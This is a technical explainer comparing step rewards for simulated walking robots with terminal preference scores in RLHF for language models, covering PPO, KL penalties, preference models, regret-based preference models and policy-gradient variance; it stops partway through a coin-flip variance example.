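# One Score per Response or a Reward at Every Step: Credit Assignment and Training Stability in Reinforcement Learning

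## How walking robots and language models are trained by reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. At each step, the program observes its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. Its environment then moves to a new state (the transition) and returns a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, usually a neural network that outputs probabilities. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. An episode is one complete attempt, from a starting state to an end.

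A simulated walking robot normally receives a step reward, a number given right after each movement. A language model that learns from human preferences normally receives a terminal reward, a single score for the whole response once it is complete. This difference in timing affects credit assignment (working out which actions deserve the reward) and training stability. The two settings also differ in ways unrelated to timing, and the effects of those differences are easy to mistake for effects of timing.

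### A simulated walker

MuJoCo is a physics engine, a program that computes how bodies move under forces. Gymnasium is a software library that packages MuJoCo robots as standard test tasks. One of the simplest robots is Hopper, a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a single foot, joined by three motorized hinges.

Hopper's state is 11 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, three joint angles and six velocities. An action is three torques, each between −1 and 1. For the transition, MuJoCo computes the next 0.008 seconds of motion. The episode ends when Hopper falls or after 1,000 steps, which is eight simulated seconds. It counts as a fall if the torso drops to 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees).

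Gymnasium's *Hopper* page gives the reward as a bonus for staying upright, plus forward speed, minus a cost for large torques. With the default settings, and with $x_t$ for the torso's horizontal position in metres, this is

$$r_t = 1 + \frac{x_{t+1}-x_t}{0.008} - 0.001\,(a_1^2+a_2^2+a_3^2).$$

Suppose the torso moves 1.6 centimetres forward in one 0.008-second step, under torques of 0.5, −0.8 and 0.3. The speed is 0.016 / 0.008 = 2 metres per second. The squared torques sum to 0.98, so the control cost is 0.00098, and the reward is 1 + 2 − 0.00098 = 2.99902. The total over a thousand such steps is about 2,999. Gymnasium lists a reward threshold of 3,800 for the task, which requires an average speed of about 2.8 metres per second over a full-length episode.

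The formula has no penalty for falling. If Hopper falls at step 200 of the run above, it loses only the rewards from the remaining 800 steps, about 2,400. A torque that tips the torso too far forward can therefore raise the speed term for a few steps but greatly reduce the total reward. Step rewards make credit assignment easier here, but they do not eliminate the problem, because an action affects later rewards as well as the immediate one.

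Humanoid is a harder task of the same kind, with a three-dimensional body, 17 torques and a state of 348 numbers. According to Gymnasium's *Humanoid* page, the reward at each step is 5 for staying up plus 1.25 times the forward speed, minus penalties for large torques and hard contacts. A humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps collects nearly 5,000, and walking at one metre per second adds only 1,250.

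### A language model that answers a prompt

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the prompt and all the tokens written so far. An action is the choice of the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The episode ends when the model outputs an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit.

Because no formula measures whether a summary is good or an answer is helpful, researchers train a second network, the preference model (or reward model), to predict what people would choose. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four texts. The researchers had found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained scores on an absolute scale, and that comparisons were almost as useful as such scores.

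*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. First, contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts from best to worst, and the researchers trained a preference model on every pair within each ranking. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to train the fine-tuned model to write responses that the preference model scored highly.

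The preference model learns through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning scores into probabilities of winning a comparison. Write $R_\phi(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the response that the labeler preferred and $y_l$ for the other one. The predicted probability of the labeler's choice is

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(R_\phi(x,y_w) - R_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

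and training minimises the average of $-\log P$. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three gives 95%. If the preferred response leads by one point, the loss is 0.31, and if it trails by one point the loss is 1.31. Only differences enter the formula, so the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written answers averaged zero.

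Preference models predict human choices imperfectly. In a test with labelers whose choices were not used in training, the models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the preferred response 69.6% of the time. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so no model could be expected to reach 100%.

In practice, the score comes from a single position in the text. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt an earlier OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts. Their preference model outputs a number at every token, but the training loss uses only the number at the end-of-sequence token. In one summary, the numbers start at −4.87, fall to −7.04 around the fifth token, and reach 0.24 on the closing question mark and 0.65 on the end-of-sequence token, so the score is 0.65. Training never tied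 the other values to any human judgement, even though they look like running scores of the text.

A response that hits the length limit has no end-of-sequence token, so it has no valid score. Huang and colleagues give it a score of −1, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses −10. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also recommends a penalty, because preference models give unpredictable scores to truncated text.

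### What the language model receives at each token

If the preference score were the only reward, the policy could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a charge for departing from the original model:

$$R(x,y) = R_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the preference model is valid. It also preserves some variety in the output. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, it kept the text coherent and on topic, which the labelers had not been judging.

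The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits into one term per token. This gives the reward that the training algorithm, PPO, receives at token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens:

$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} R_\phi(x,y) & \text{if } t=T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

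Huang and colleagues set β to 0.05. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the penalty is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. A token that the policy makes less likely than the reference model does gets a small bonus instead, but the average penalty, weighted by the policy's own probabilities, cannot be negative. In one of their logged responses, the preference score on the last token is 4.50, and the remaining rewards are all KL terms.

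Strictly speaking, the language model receives a reward at every token. But the KL terms depend only on the two models' probabilities, so only the score at the end of the response, called the "terminal reward", contains information about what people prefer.

The KL terms also discourage long responses, because each additional token lowers the total reward on average. Hopper, by contrast, receives a bonus for each additional step it stays upright. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025), which trains models to reason at length, adds an explicit reward for longer responses to offset the effect of the KL terms.

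Ouyang and colleagues describe the same arrangement as a bandit, a problem with a single decision. The model receives a prompt and produces a whole response, and the episode ends. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) distinguishes this completion-level view from the token-level view, in which every token is an action. PPO normally works at the token level.

### Return, value and advantage

The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards. The reward-to-go $G_t$ is the sum from step $t$ onwards, since an action cannot affect rewards that came before it:

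$$G = \sum_{k=1}^{T} r_k, \qquad G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k.$$

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its size. *Back to Basics* (2024) describes how RLHF usually sets γ to 1, so the token rewards add up to the reward of the whole response.

Without discounting, the reward-to-go in the steady Hopper run above falls from 2,999 at the first step to 3 at the last. In a response with a score of 4.50, the reward-to-go is 4.50 at every token, apart from the small KL terms.

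The value function $V(s)$ is the average reward-to-go from state $s$ when the policy chooses all the actions from there. For a half-written answer, this is the average final score over all the ways in which the policy might finish it, less the KL charges still to come. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the same average after a particular first action $a$. The advantage is the difference between the two:

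$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a half-written answer would score 1.0 on average, and that adding the word "however" would raise the average to 1.6. The advantage of "however" in that state is 0.6. A torque that lowers Hopper's expected reward-to-go from 1,500 to 1,400 has an advantage of −100, even if the reward at that step is higher than usual. Credit assignment means estimating these advantages. They can't be observed directly because each episode shows the outcome of only one sequence of actions.

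Before updating the policy, the algorithm can subtract a baseline from the return or the reward-to-go. If Hopper earns 2,999 in one run and 2,950 in another, the raw returns strongly reinforce the actions in both. Subtracting a typical return of 2,975 leaves 24 and −25, so the update makes the actions in the first run more likely and those in the second less likely. A baseline that does not depend on the chosen action reduces the noise and leaves the expected update unchanged. The usual choice is an estimate of $V(s)$ from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the reward-to-go.

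### How PPO updates the policy

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, who tested it on Hopper and other simulated robots before it became the standard method for RLHF. PPO runs the current policy to collect a batch of experience, and estimates the advantage of each action with the help of the critic. It then makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of actions with positive advantages and lowering that of the others, while the critic trains on the same data. After that it discards the batch and collects a new one. Several passes over the same data can push the policy too far, so PPO limits them by clipping. Let $w_t$ be the probability that the new policy gives to an action, divided by the probability under the policy that collected the batch. PPO maximises the average of

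$$\min\big(w_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(w_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

where $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage and ε is typically 0.2. Take a token with a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage. Raising its probability improves the objective up to 0.12, and beyond that there is nothing more to gain. With a negative advantage, the gain stops at 0.08. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, clipping does not apply and the objective still pushes it back.

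Schulman and colleagues tested PPO with and without clipping on seven MuJoCo tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO with clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same method without clipping or any other limit on its updates averaged −0.39, mostly because it did far worse than random on one task. Large updates can therefore ruin training even when a reward arrives at every step.

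The clipped objective is the same for language models, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still presents it in this form as the method to improve on. Clipping restrains each update relative to the policy that collected the latest batch, while the KL penalty discourages total drift from the reference model over all of training. RLHF also needs more networks. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, count four that have to work together: the policy, the critic, the preference model and the reference model. The critic commonly starts as a copy of the preference model, as it did in the work of Ouyang and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues.

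Walking robots and language models can be trained with similar numbers of rewards but very different numbers of actions. Schulman and colleagues trained for one million time steps per task, which gave them one million rewards. Huang and colleagues trained on one million responses of up to 53 tokens each, so about one million scores had to cover as many as 53 million token choices.

### Differences other than timing

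The robot policy and the language model differed greatly in size and ability when reward training began. The robot policy of Schulman and colleagues started out acting at random. It was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, or roughly 5,000 parameters for Hopper. Ziegler and colleagues began with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that could already write fluent English.

Transitions are deterministic in both examples. Appending a token to a text involves no chance, and MuJoCo's *Simulation* chapter describes its simulations as deterministic, so in Hopper the same full state and the same torques lead to the same next state. According to Gymnasium's *MuJoCo* overview, the tasks' randomness comes from a little noise that the library adds to the starting state. The rest of the variation between episodes comes from the policy, which samples its actions. The physics can still amplify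 small differences, so two nearly identical runs may soon diverge.

| | Simulated walker (Hopper) | Language model in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Small network that acts at random | Large pretrained model, usually fine-tuned on human-written answers |
| Action space | Three continuous torques | One token from a large vocabulary (50,257 for GPT-2) |
| Randomness of transitions | None; slight noise in the starting pose | None; the prompt varies |
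| Episode length | Up to 1,000 steps | 24 tokens in the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, up to 53 for Huang and colleagues; often far more in chat |
| Source of the reward | Written formula | Learned preference model, plus a written formula for the KL charge |

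## Reward timing, reward detail and where the reward comes from

Researchers often describe a reward as "dense" or "sparse", and each word covers several properties. For example, *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) calls a robot's success label sparse. The label arrives once per attempt, has only two values, and on a long task the robot may almost never succeed. Each of these properties can slow learning, but a reward can have one without the others.

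Rewards can differ in four distinct ways: when they arrive, how often they are nonzero, how many values they can take, and where they come from. The source may be a written formula, a preference model, or a verifier (a program that checks an answer, such as a set of unit tests for code). "Step reward" and "terminal reward" refer only to timing, and "graded" and "binary" only to the number of possible values.

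### Some hard cases

The preference score in RLHF is a graded terminal reward. Two different responses to a prompt almost never get exactly the same score, so training can favor one over the other even if both are poor.

A coding exercise with unit tests also gives a terminal reward, but a binary one. If a model passes on one attempt in 50, four attempts will all fail about 92% of the time, and the training algorithm can't distinguish a nearly correct program from a useless one when both score zero. The reward arrives at the same point as in RLHF, so the difficulty comes from having only two reward values and rarely getting the higher one. The rewards also come from different sources. Unit tests run the code, though they can miss bugs, whereas a preference model only predicts what a person would choose.

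RLHF applies a KL penalty to each token, so its reward is dense if we consider only when and how often it arrives, even though only the final score reflects what people prefer. Similarly, a robot task may give −1 at every step until the robot reaches a goal, which is a common way to encourage speed. The reward is the same after a good step as after a bad one, so only the length of the episode distinguishes a good run from a poor one.

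Now take a Hopper that receives nothing until the end of the episode and is then paid for the distance it has covered. The speed terms in its usual reward add up to exactly this, because all the intermediate positions cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{x_{t+1}-x_t}{0.008}=\frac{x_{T+1}-x_1}{0.008}.$$

A run at 2 metres per second for 1,000 steps of 0.008 seconds covers 16 metres. It earns either a reward of 2 at each step or a single reward of 16 / 0.008 = 2,000 at the end, so the return without discounting is the same. The reward at the end is still graded and still comes from a formula, so moving the reward there isolates the effect of timing much better than comparing a robot with a language model does.

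| Reward | When it arrives | How often it is non-zero | Values | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper's usual reward | Every step | Almost always | Graded | Formula |
| Hopper, paid for final distance | End | Once in almost every episode | Graded | Formula |
| −1 per step until the goal | Every step | Always | One | Formula |
| RLHF preference score | End | Once in almost every episode | Graded | Preference model |
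| Unit tests | End | Only in episodes that pass | Two | Verifier |
| KL charge | Every token | Almost always | Graded | Formula |
| Reward learned from short clips | Every step | Almost always | Graded | Preference model |

### Step rewards from human comparisons

The last row of the table shows that human preferences need not produce a terminal reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper that popularized training on human preferences, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots on a reward at every step. The reward came from a network trained on people's comparisons of short video clips.

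Each MuJoCo clip lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps depending on the task. A person watched two clips and chose the better one, called a tie or said that they could not compare them. The reward network takes the observation and action at a single step and outputs a number $\hat r$. The predicted probability that clip 1 beats clip 2 depends on the sums of these numbers:

$$P(\text{clip 1 beats clip 2})=\sigma\Big(\sum_{t}\hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)-\sum_{t}\hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)\Big).$$

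This is the Bradley–Terry formula that RLHF uses for whole responses, with a sum of step rewards in place of the single score. If one 30-step clip averages 0.10 per step and the other 0.05, the sums are 3.0 and 1.5, and people should prefer the first clip 82% of the time. The sum has no discount, so the formula assumes that people do not care when in the clip something good happens.

Here, the training loss uses the number for every step, unlike in the preference model of Huang and colleagues. The policy then receives each number as the reward for that step. The timing of the reward therefore depends on how researchers fit and use the network, not on whether the labels are comparisons.

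Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight MuJoCo tasks, including Hopper and a four-legged robot called Ant. They hid the true reward from the policy and used it to measure the results. One version learned from 700 human comparisons, equivalent to about 35 minutes of video. Others learned from 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons made by a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. For reference, they also trained other policies directly on the true reward.

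With 700 labels, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in all eight tasks. Human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as the program's. With 1,400 of the program's labels, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, which is surprising because the program based its labels on that reward.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be "slightly better shaped". A well-shaped reward gives credit for progress before the payoff arrives. The learned reward was positive for behavior that was typically followed by high rewards, so the reward network may have done some of the credit assignment. They did not test this explanation separately.

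They expected human feedback to have a similar advantage, and on Ant the human labels clearly beat the program's. The instructions had told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which proved to be useful shaping. The task's own reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. The human result comes from a single run, while the others are averages of five runs, so some of the margin may be luck. Human feedback also helped in Enduro, an Atari racing game in which a policy that explores at random rarely passes another car. People tended to reward any progress towards passing, and the resulting policy beat one trained on the game's own score.

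Step rewards did not guarantee stable training. On the MuJoCo tasks, training was less stable and more variable with learned rewards than with the true reward, although average performance was similar. Both rewards arrived at every step, so timing cannot explain the difference. The learned reward was imperfect and kept changing as new comparisons came in.

Collecting all the comparisons at the start gave worse results. In the Atari game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long volleys. The reward network had captured only part of the true reward because it had not been trained on the situations the policy reached later.

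Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. With single frames, they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. People also needed some time to understand even a very short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which viewing time grew in proportion to clip length.

Robotics researchers still learn step rewards from judgments of short segments. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses 50-step segments from Hopper and three other MuJoCo robots. A program that imitates users with different tastes labels each segment "good" or "bad". The reward network averages its step rewards over the segment to predict this label, and so learns a graded reward for each step from one binary label per segment.

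Torne and colleagues instead ask people to compare whole attempts by real robots, because two short clips may be hard to compare if they show different stages of a task. Their network scores each moment of an attempt based on everything the robot has observed so far, then adds up the scores. On four real and two simulated tasks, such as folding shorts and setting a table, the method improved on sparse rewards and on ordinary preference learning by 38 percentage points.

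That gain may have causes other than denser rewards. People judged each pair on several criteria, such as speed and carefulness, instead of giving one overall verdict. In addition, the policy learned from each attempt's total score on each criterion rather than from the moment-by-moment scores.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

A comparison of two clips depends only on each clip's total reward, so many different step rewards can explain it. If the network gives the five steps of a clip rewards of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, it predicts the same result against any other clip as if it had given them 0, 0, 5, 0 and 0. But the policy learns from the first set of rewards that all five actions were equally good, and from the second that only the third mattered.

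Other comparisons can narrow the choice if they contain some of the same steps in different combinations. However, a limited number of labels leaves much of the detail in the network's output undetermined. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a basic weakness of methods that learn from segments and then train the policy on single steps. The network is trained to rank whole segments, and no label checks its output for a single step.

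Their own method does not rely on the individual step values. It sums the network's outputs over a segment to get $A_\phi(\tau)$, then trains the policy to imitate every action in that segment with the same weight, $\exp(A_\phi(\tau)/\lambda)$. With λ = 1, a segment with a sum of 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with a sum of 0. A larger λ makes the weights more equal, while a very small λ means only a few segments have any influence.

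Taranovic and colleagues report better results than existing preference-based methods on simulated manipulation and locomotion tasks. The labels came from a program with access to expert measures such as the true reward, so the experiments do not test how well the method works with human judgments. The results still suggest that coarse credit for a whole segment can be more useful than seemingly precise credit for each step when the labels do not determine the step values.

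Even with unlimited comparisons, how much people's choices reveal about the reward depends on what they may compare and how noisy their choices are. Noise can help because the rate at which people choose the better trajectory then shows how much better it is. A rate of 95% indicates a larger difference than a rate of 55%, whereas people who always choose the better trajectory reveal only the order. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that noisy comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward except for a form of potential-based shaping and the rewards of transitions that can never occur. Potential-based shaping adds the change in some function of the state to each step's reward, and these changes cancel in the sum.

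More flexible comparisons narrow down the step rewards further, particularly if they include a single step against an empty trajectory. An empty trajectory has a return of zero, so it would fix the level of the step rewards. In practice nobody makes that comparison, and comparing clips of equal length doesn't determine the level. Adding a constant $c$ to every step reward raises the sum of each $n$-step clip by $cn$, so the difference between two clips stays the same.

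The constant can nevertheless change which policy is best if episodes vary in length. Suppose a learned reward gives Hopper 3 per step, and compare a full run of 1,000 steps with a fall after 20. Then subtract 4 from every step's reward:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{before:}\quad & 1{,}000\times 3=3{,}000 \;>\; 20\times 3=60\\
\text{after:}\quad & 1{,}000\times(-1)=-1{,}000 \;<\; 20\times(-1)=-20
\end{aligned}$$

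Both versions fit every comparison of equal-length clips equally well, but under the second one Hopper gets a higher total reward by falling over. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the opposite case in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). There, a penalty of −1 per step on the way to a goal becomes a bonus of +1, so every optimal policy avoids the goal.

If all episodes have the same length, a constant added to the reward at every step changes every return by the same amount and does no harm. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their tasks and replaced the rule that ends an episode after a fall with a penalty. They did not cite the constant's effect as their reason, but said that the end of an episode reveals information about the task. They also noted that the labels do not determine the overall level of the reward, and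 they normalized the learned rewards to an average of zero. If episodes could still have ended early, that choice of zero could have affected whether a robot gained or lost reward by staying upright.

Adding a constant to the score of a whole response has no such effect, because the constant applies exactly once per response. If two responses score 4.5 and 3.0, subtracting 4 gives 0.5 and −1.0, and the first is still 1.5 higher, whatever their lengths.

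This holds only if rewards are undiscounted, as they usually are in RLHF, and the shift applies to every response. The second condition can fail when truncated responses get a hand-written penalty, and the zero point of the learned score then matters again. Huang and colleagues, for example, give truncated responses a fixed score of −1. If the preference model's scores happened to average −5, the policy would gain by never finishing its responses.

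### Whether people judge rewards or decisions

The formula for clips assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip, which researchers call its partial return. Knox and colleagues argue that people also consider where a clip starts and ends. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car driving fast towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Only the second clip includes a penalty for touching the wall, so the first has the higher partial return, but most people would probably still prefer the second.

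Their alternative is the regret model, in which people judge how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. Write $V^*$ and $Q^*$ for the value and action value when the best policy chooses all later actions, and $A^*=Q^*-V^*$ for the optimal advantage. The optimal advantage is zero for a best action and negative for any other. The regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret}=\sum_t\big(V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)=-\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t),$$

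and the predicted probability of choosing clip 1 is σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1). If transitions are deterministic, most of the values cancel. The regret is then the value of the first state, minus the rewards in the clip and the value of the last state.

For example, a robot on a grid might receive a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and the other shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. Each step away from the goal has a reward of −1 and makes the remaining route one step longer, so its optimal advantage is −2. The first clip therefore has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, and the regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

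To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, with rewards expressed in dollars, and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The average loss on held-out preferences was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for always assigning each option a 50% probability. At these losses, the partial return model typically assigned a probability of about 54% to the choice a person made, and the regret model about 57%. The regret model did better, but neither predicted individual choices well.

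Other results from the same game support the regret model more strongly. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favor the clip that ended in a better position relative to its start. Reward functions learned through the regret model also led to near-optimal policies more often when there were few preferences, though both models led to near-optimal policies when there were more.

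The regret model assumes that people can recognize a good decision, which is harder in a task they do not know well. Instructions may also influence the result. Christiano and colleagues told their raters to consider only events they saw in the clip, which pushes people towards partial return. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that partial return remains appealing because it makes learning a reward function simpler. The regret model needs the optimal values for the learned reward, which change whenever the reward changes.

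A similar question came up in earlier work, where people rated single actions instead of comparing clips. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways to interpret these ratings. Some methods use the rating as the reward itself. TAMER treats it as an estimate of the action's value under the policy the person has in mind, while COACH treats it as the action's advantage over the robot's current policy. Under COACH's interpretation, praise for an action should fade once the robot takes it regularly. In tests with artificial feedback, whether these methods converged depended on whether the feedback matched the assumed interpretation.

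If people do judge by regret, a network trained with the partial-return formula learns the optimal advantage $A^*$ instead of the reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that both formulas compare sums of some number per step, and the network learns whatever number explains people's choices.

Using $A^*$ as a reward by mistake is fairly harmless if the network has learned it exactly. The best action in every state then has a reward of 0, and all other actions have negative rewards. The highest possible return from any state is 0, and a policy reaches it only by taking a best action at every step. The best policies are therefore the same as under the true reward. They also stay the same for any discount, because no later gain can make up for a poor action now.

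Such a reward makes credit assignment much easier, since the people who gave the preferences have already considered the later consequences of each action, and the reward at each step reflects whether the action was a mistake. In simulations on 100 small grid tasks, with 100,000 artificial regret-based preferences for each, a standard learning algorithm learned faster from the estimated advantage than from the true reward. This could help explain why the learned rewards of Christiano and colleagues sometimes worked better than the true ones. It can't be the whole explanation, because the program in their experiments labeled clips by partial return, not regret.

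Errors in the estimate bring back the problem of the constant. If the best action in each state has a reward slightly above zero, a policy can increase its total reward by going in circles forever. If that reward is slightly below zero, the policy can do better by ending the episode early. Knox and colleagues reduce the error by adding steps after the end of an episode, each with a reward fixed at zero. Two clips of equal length can then contain different numbers of real steps, so a constant added to the reward for every real step no longer cancels when the clips are compared. In 30 grid tasks, this moved the best action's estimated reward in each state closer to zero, but not all the way.

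The two models of preference make the same prediction for a single answer to a prompt. Both responses start from the same prompt, appending tokens involves no chance, and both episodes end with the response, so the difference in regret equals the difference in return. The models' disagreement matters for clips from the middle of an episode and for conversations that continue after the response.

In a conversation, RLHF usually trains the model to maximize the score of the current response alone. Knox and colleagues object that if the score is a reward, this ignores later turns without explanation. If the score is instead an optimal advantage, choosing the highest-scoring response at each turn is also best for the whole conversation. The training code is the same under both interpretations.

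Both interpretations treat the whole response as one action, so neither assigns credit within it. Assigning credit to individual tokens requires another method, which splits the score among them.

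## How a late reward enters the policy gradient

PPO, REINFORCE and related methods improve a policy by estimating a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises the expected return fastest. The estimate is noisy because it comes from a sample of episodes. Without discounting, giving the same total reward later in an episode does not change the true gradient, but it removes one simple way of reducing the noise and makes noise reduction depend more on the critic.

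### Whole return and reward-to-go

Write θ for the policy's parameters, τ for an episode and $P_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability of that episode under the policy. The expected return is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,G(\tau).$$

Changing θ makes some episodes more likely and others less likely, but the return of any given episode stays the same. The derivative of log *x* is 1/*x*, so $\nabla P_\theta = P_\theta\,\nabla\log P_\theta$, and therefore

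$$\nabla J=\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,G(\tau)\,\nabla\log P_\theta(\tau)=\mathbb E\big[\,G\,\nabla\log P_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

This is an average over the policy's own episodes, so the algorithm can estimate it by running the policy.

The probability of an episode is the probability of its starting state, multiplied by the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each transition. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the policy's terms depend on θ, so the rest drop out:

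$$\nabla J=\mathbb E\Big[\,G\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\Big],\qquad g_t=\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The vector $g_t$ points in the direction that makes action $a_t$ more likely. The formula multiplies it by the return of the whole episode, including rewards that came before the action. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of an online course on deep reinforcement learning, shows how to leave those earlier rewards out. In any state, the average of $g_t$ over the actions that the policy might choose is zero, because probabilities always sum to 1:

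$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\sum_a\nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla 1=0.$$

When the policy chooses $a_t$, every earlier reward is already fixed. Multiplying $g_t$ by a fixed number still gives an average of zero, so earlier rewards contribute nothing to the expected gradient. This argument fails for later rewards because they can depend on the action. OpenAI's *Extra Material* compares this to someone who each morning either goes jogging or goes to work early, with equal probability. Knowing what happened yesterday leaves the chance of a jog today at 50%, but knowing that the person went to work early today rules out a jog.

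Dropping the earlier rewards leaves the reward-to-go:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\,g_t\Big].$$

The discarded terms average to zero but vary between episodes, so they only add noise. At step 901 of the steady Hopper run, for example, the reward-to-go is about 300, so the torques at that step no longer get credit for the roughly 2,700 points already earned. A baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged for the same reason: the term it adds also averages to zero.

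With a terminal reward $R$, there are no earlier rewards to drop. The reward arrives after every action, so $G_t=G=R$ at every step and

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}G_t\,g_t=R\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t.$$

The two estimators are then identical in every episode, not just on average. In RLHF, they differ only because of the KL terms. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the update for language models in this whole-response form and notes that this update does not identify which tokens caused a success or failure.

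With a single reward at the end, it makes no difference whether each token or the whole response is treated as an action. With step rewards, treating each token as an action gives lower variance, because the reward-to-go leaves out rewards from earlier steps. Jang (2026) explains this in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, correcting what he had said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He had suggested that AI companies treat a whole response as one action because treating each token as an action would make the variance grow with the square of the length. He now gives a more practical reason for scoring whole responses, which is that rewards for single tokens are hard to compute and often wrong, while qualities such as helpfulness or passing a set of tests belong to the response as a whole.

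### An example with coin flips

The noise is easy to calculate in a game of $T$ coin flips where each head earns one point. The policy has one parameter per flip, a logit $z_t$, and flip $t$ comes up heads with probability $\sigma(z_t)$. All the logits start at 0, so every coin is fair. The expected return is the sum of the probabilities of heads, and its derivative with respect to each logit is $\sigma(z_t)(1-\sigma(z_t))=1/4$. A good estimator should therefore give 1/4 for every flip.

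Let $x_t$ be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. For a single logit, $g_t$ is $x_t-\tfrac12$, which is +½ after heads and −½ after tails. Suppose the game pays the whole total $R$ at the end and the algorithm subtracts the expected return, $T/2$, as a baseline. The estimate for flip $t$ is

$$\Big(R-\frac T2\Big)\Big(x_t-\frac12\Big)=\frac14+\Big(x_t-\frac12\Big)\sum_{i\neq t}\Big(x_i-\frac12\Big).$$

The 1/4 comes from the flip's own point and is the correct answer. Each of the other $T-1$ flips adds noise of +1/4 or −1/4 with equal probability, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/16. These contributions are uncorrelated, so the estimate has a mean of 1/4 and a variance of $(T-1)/16$.

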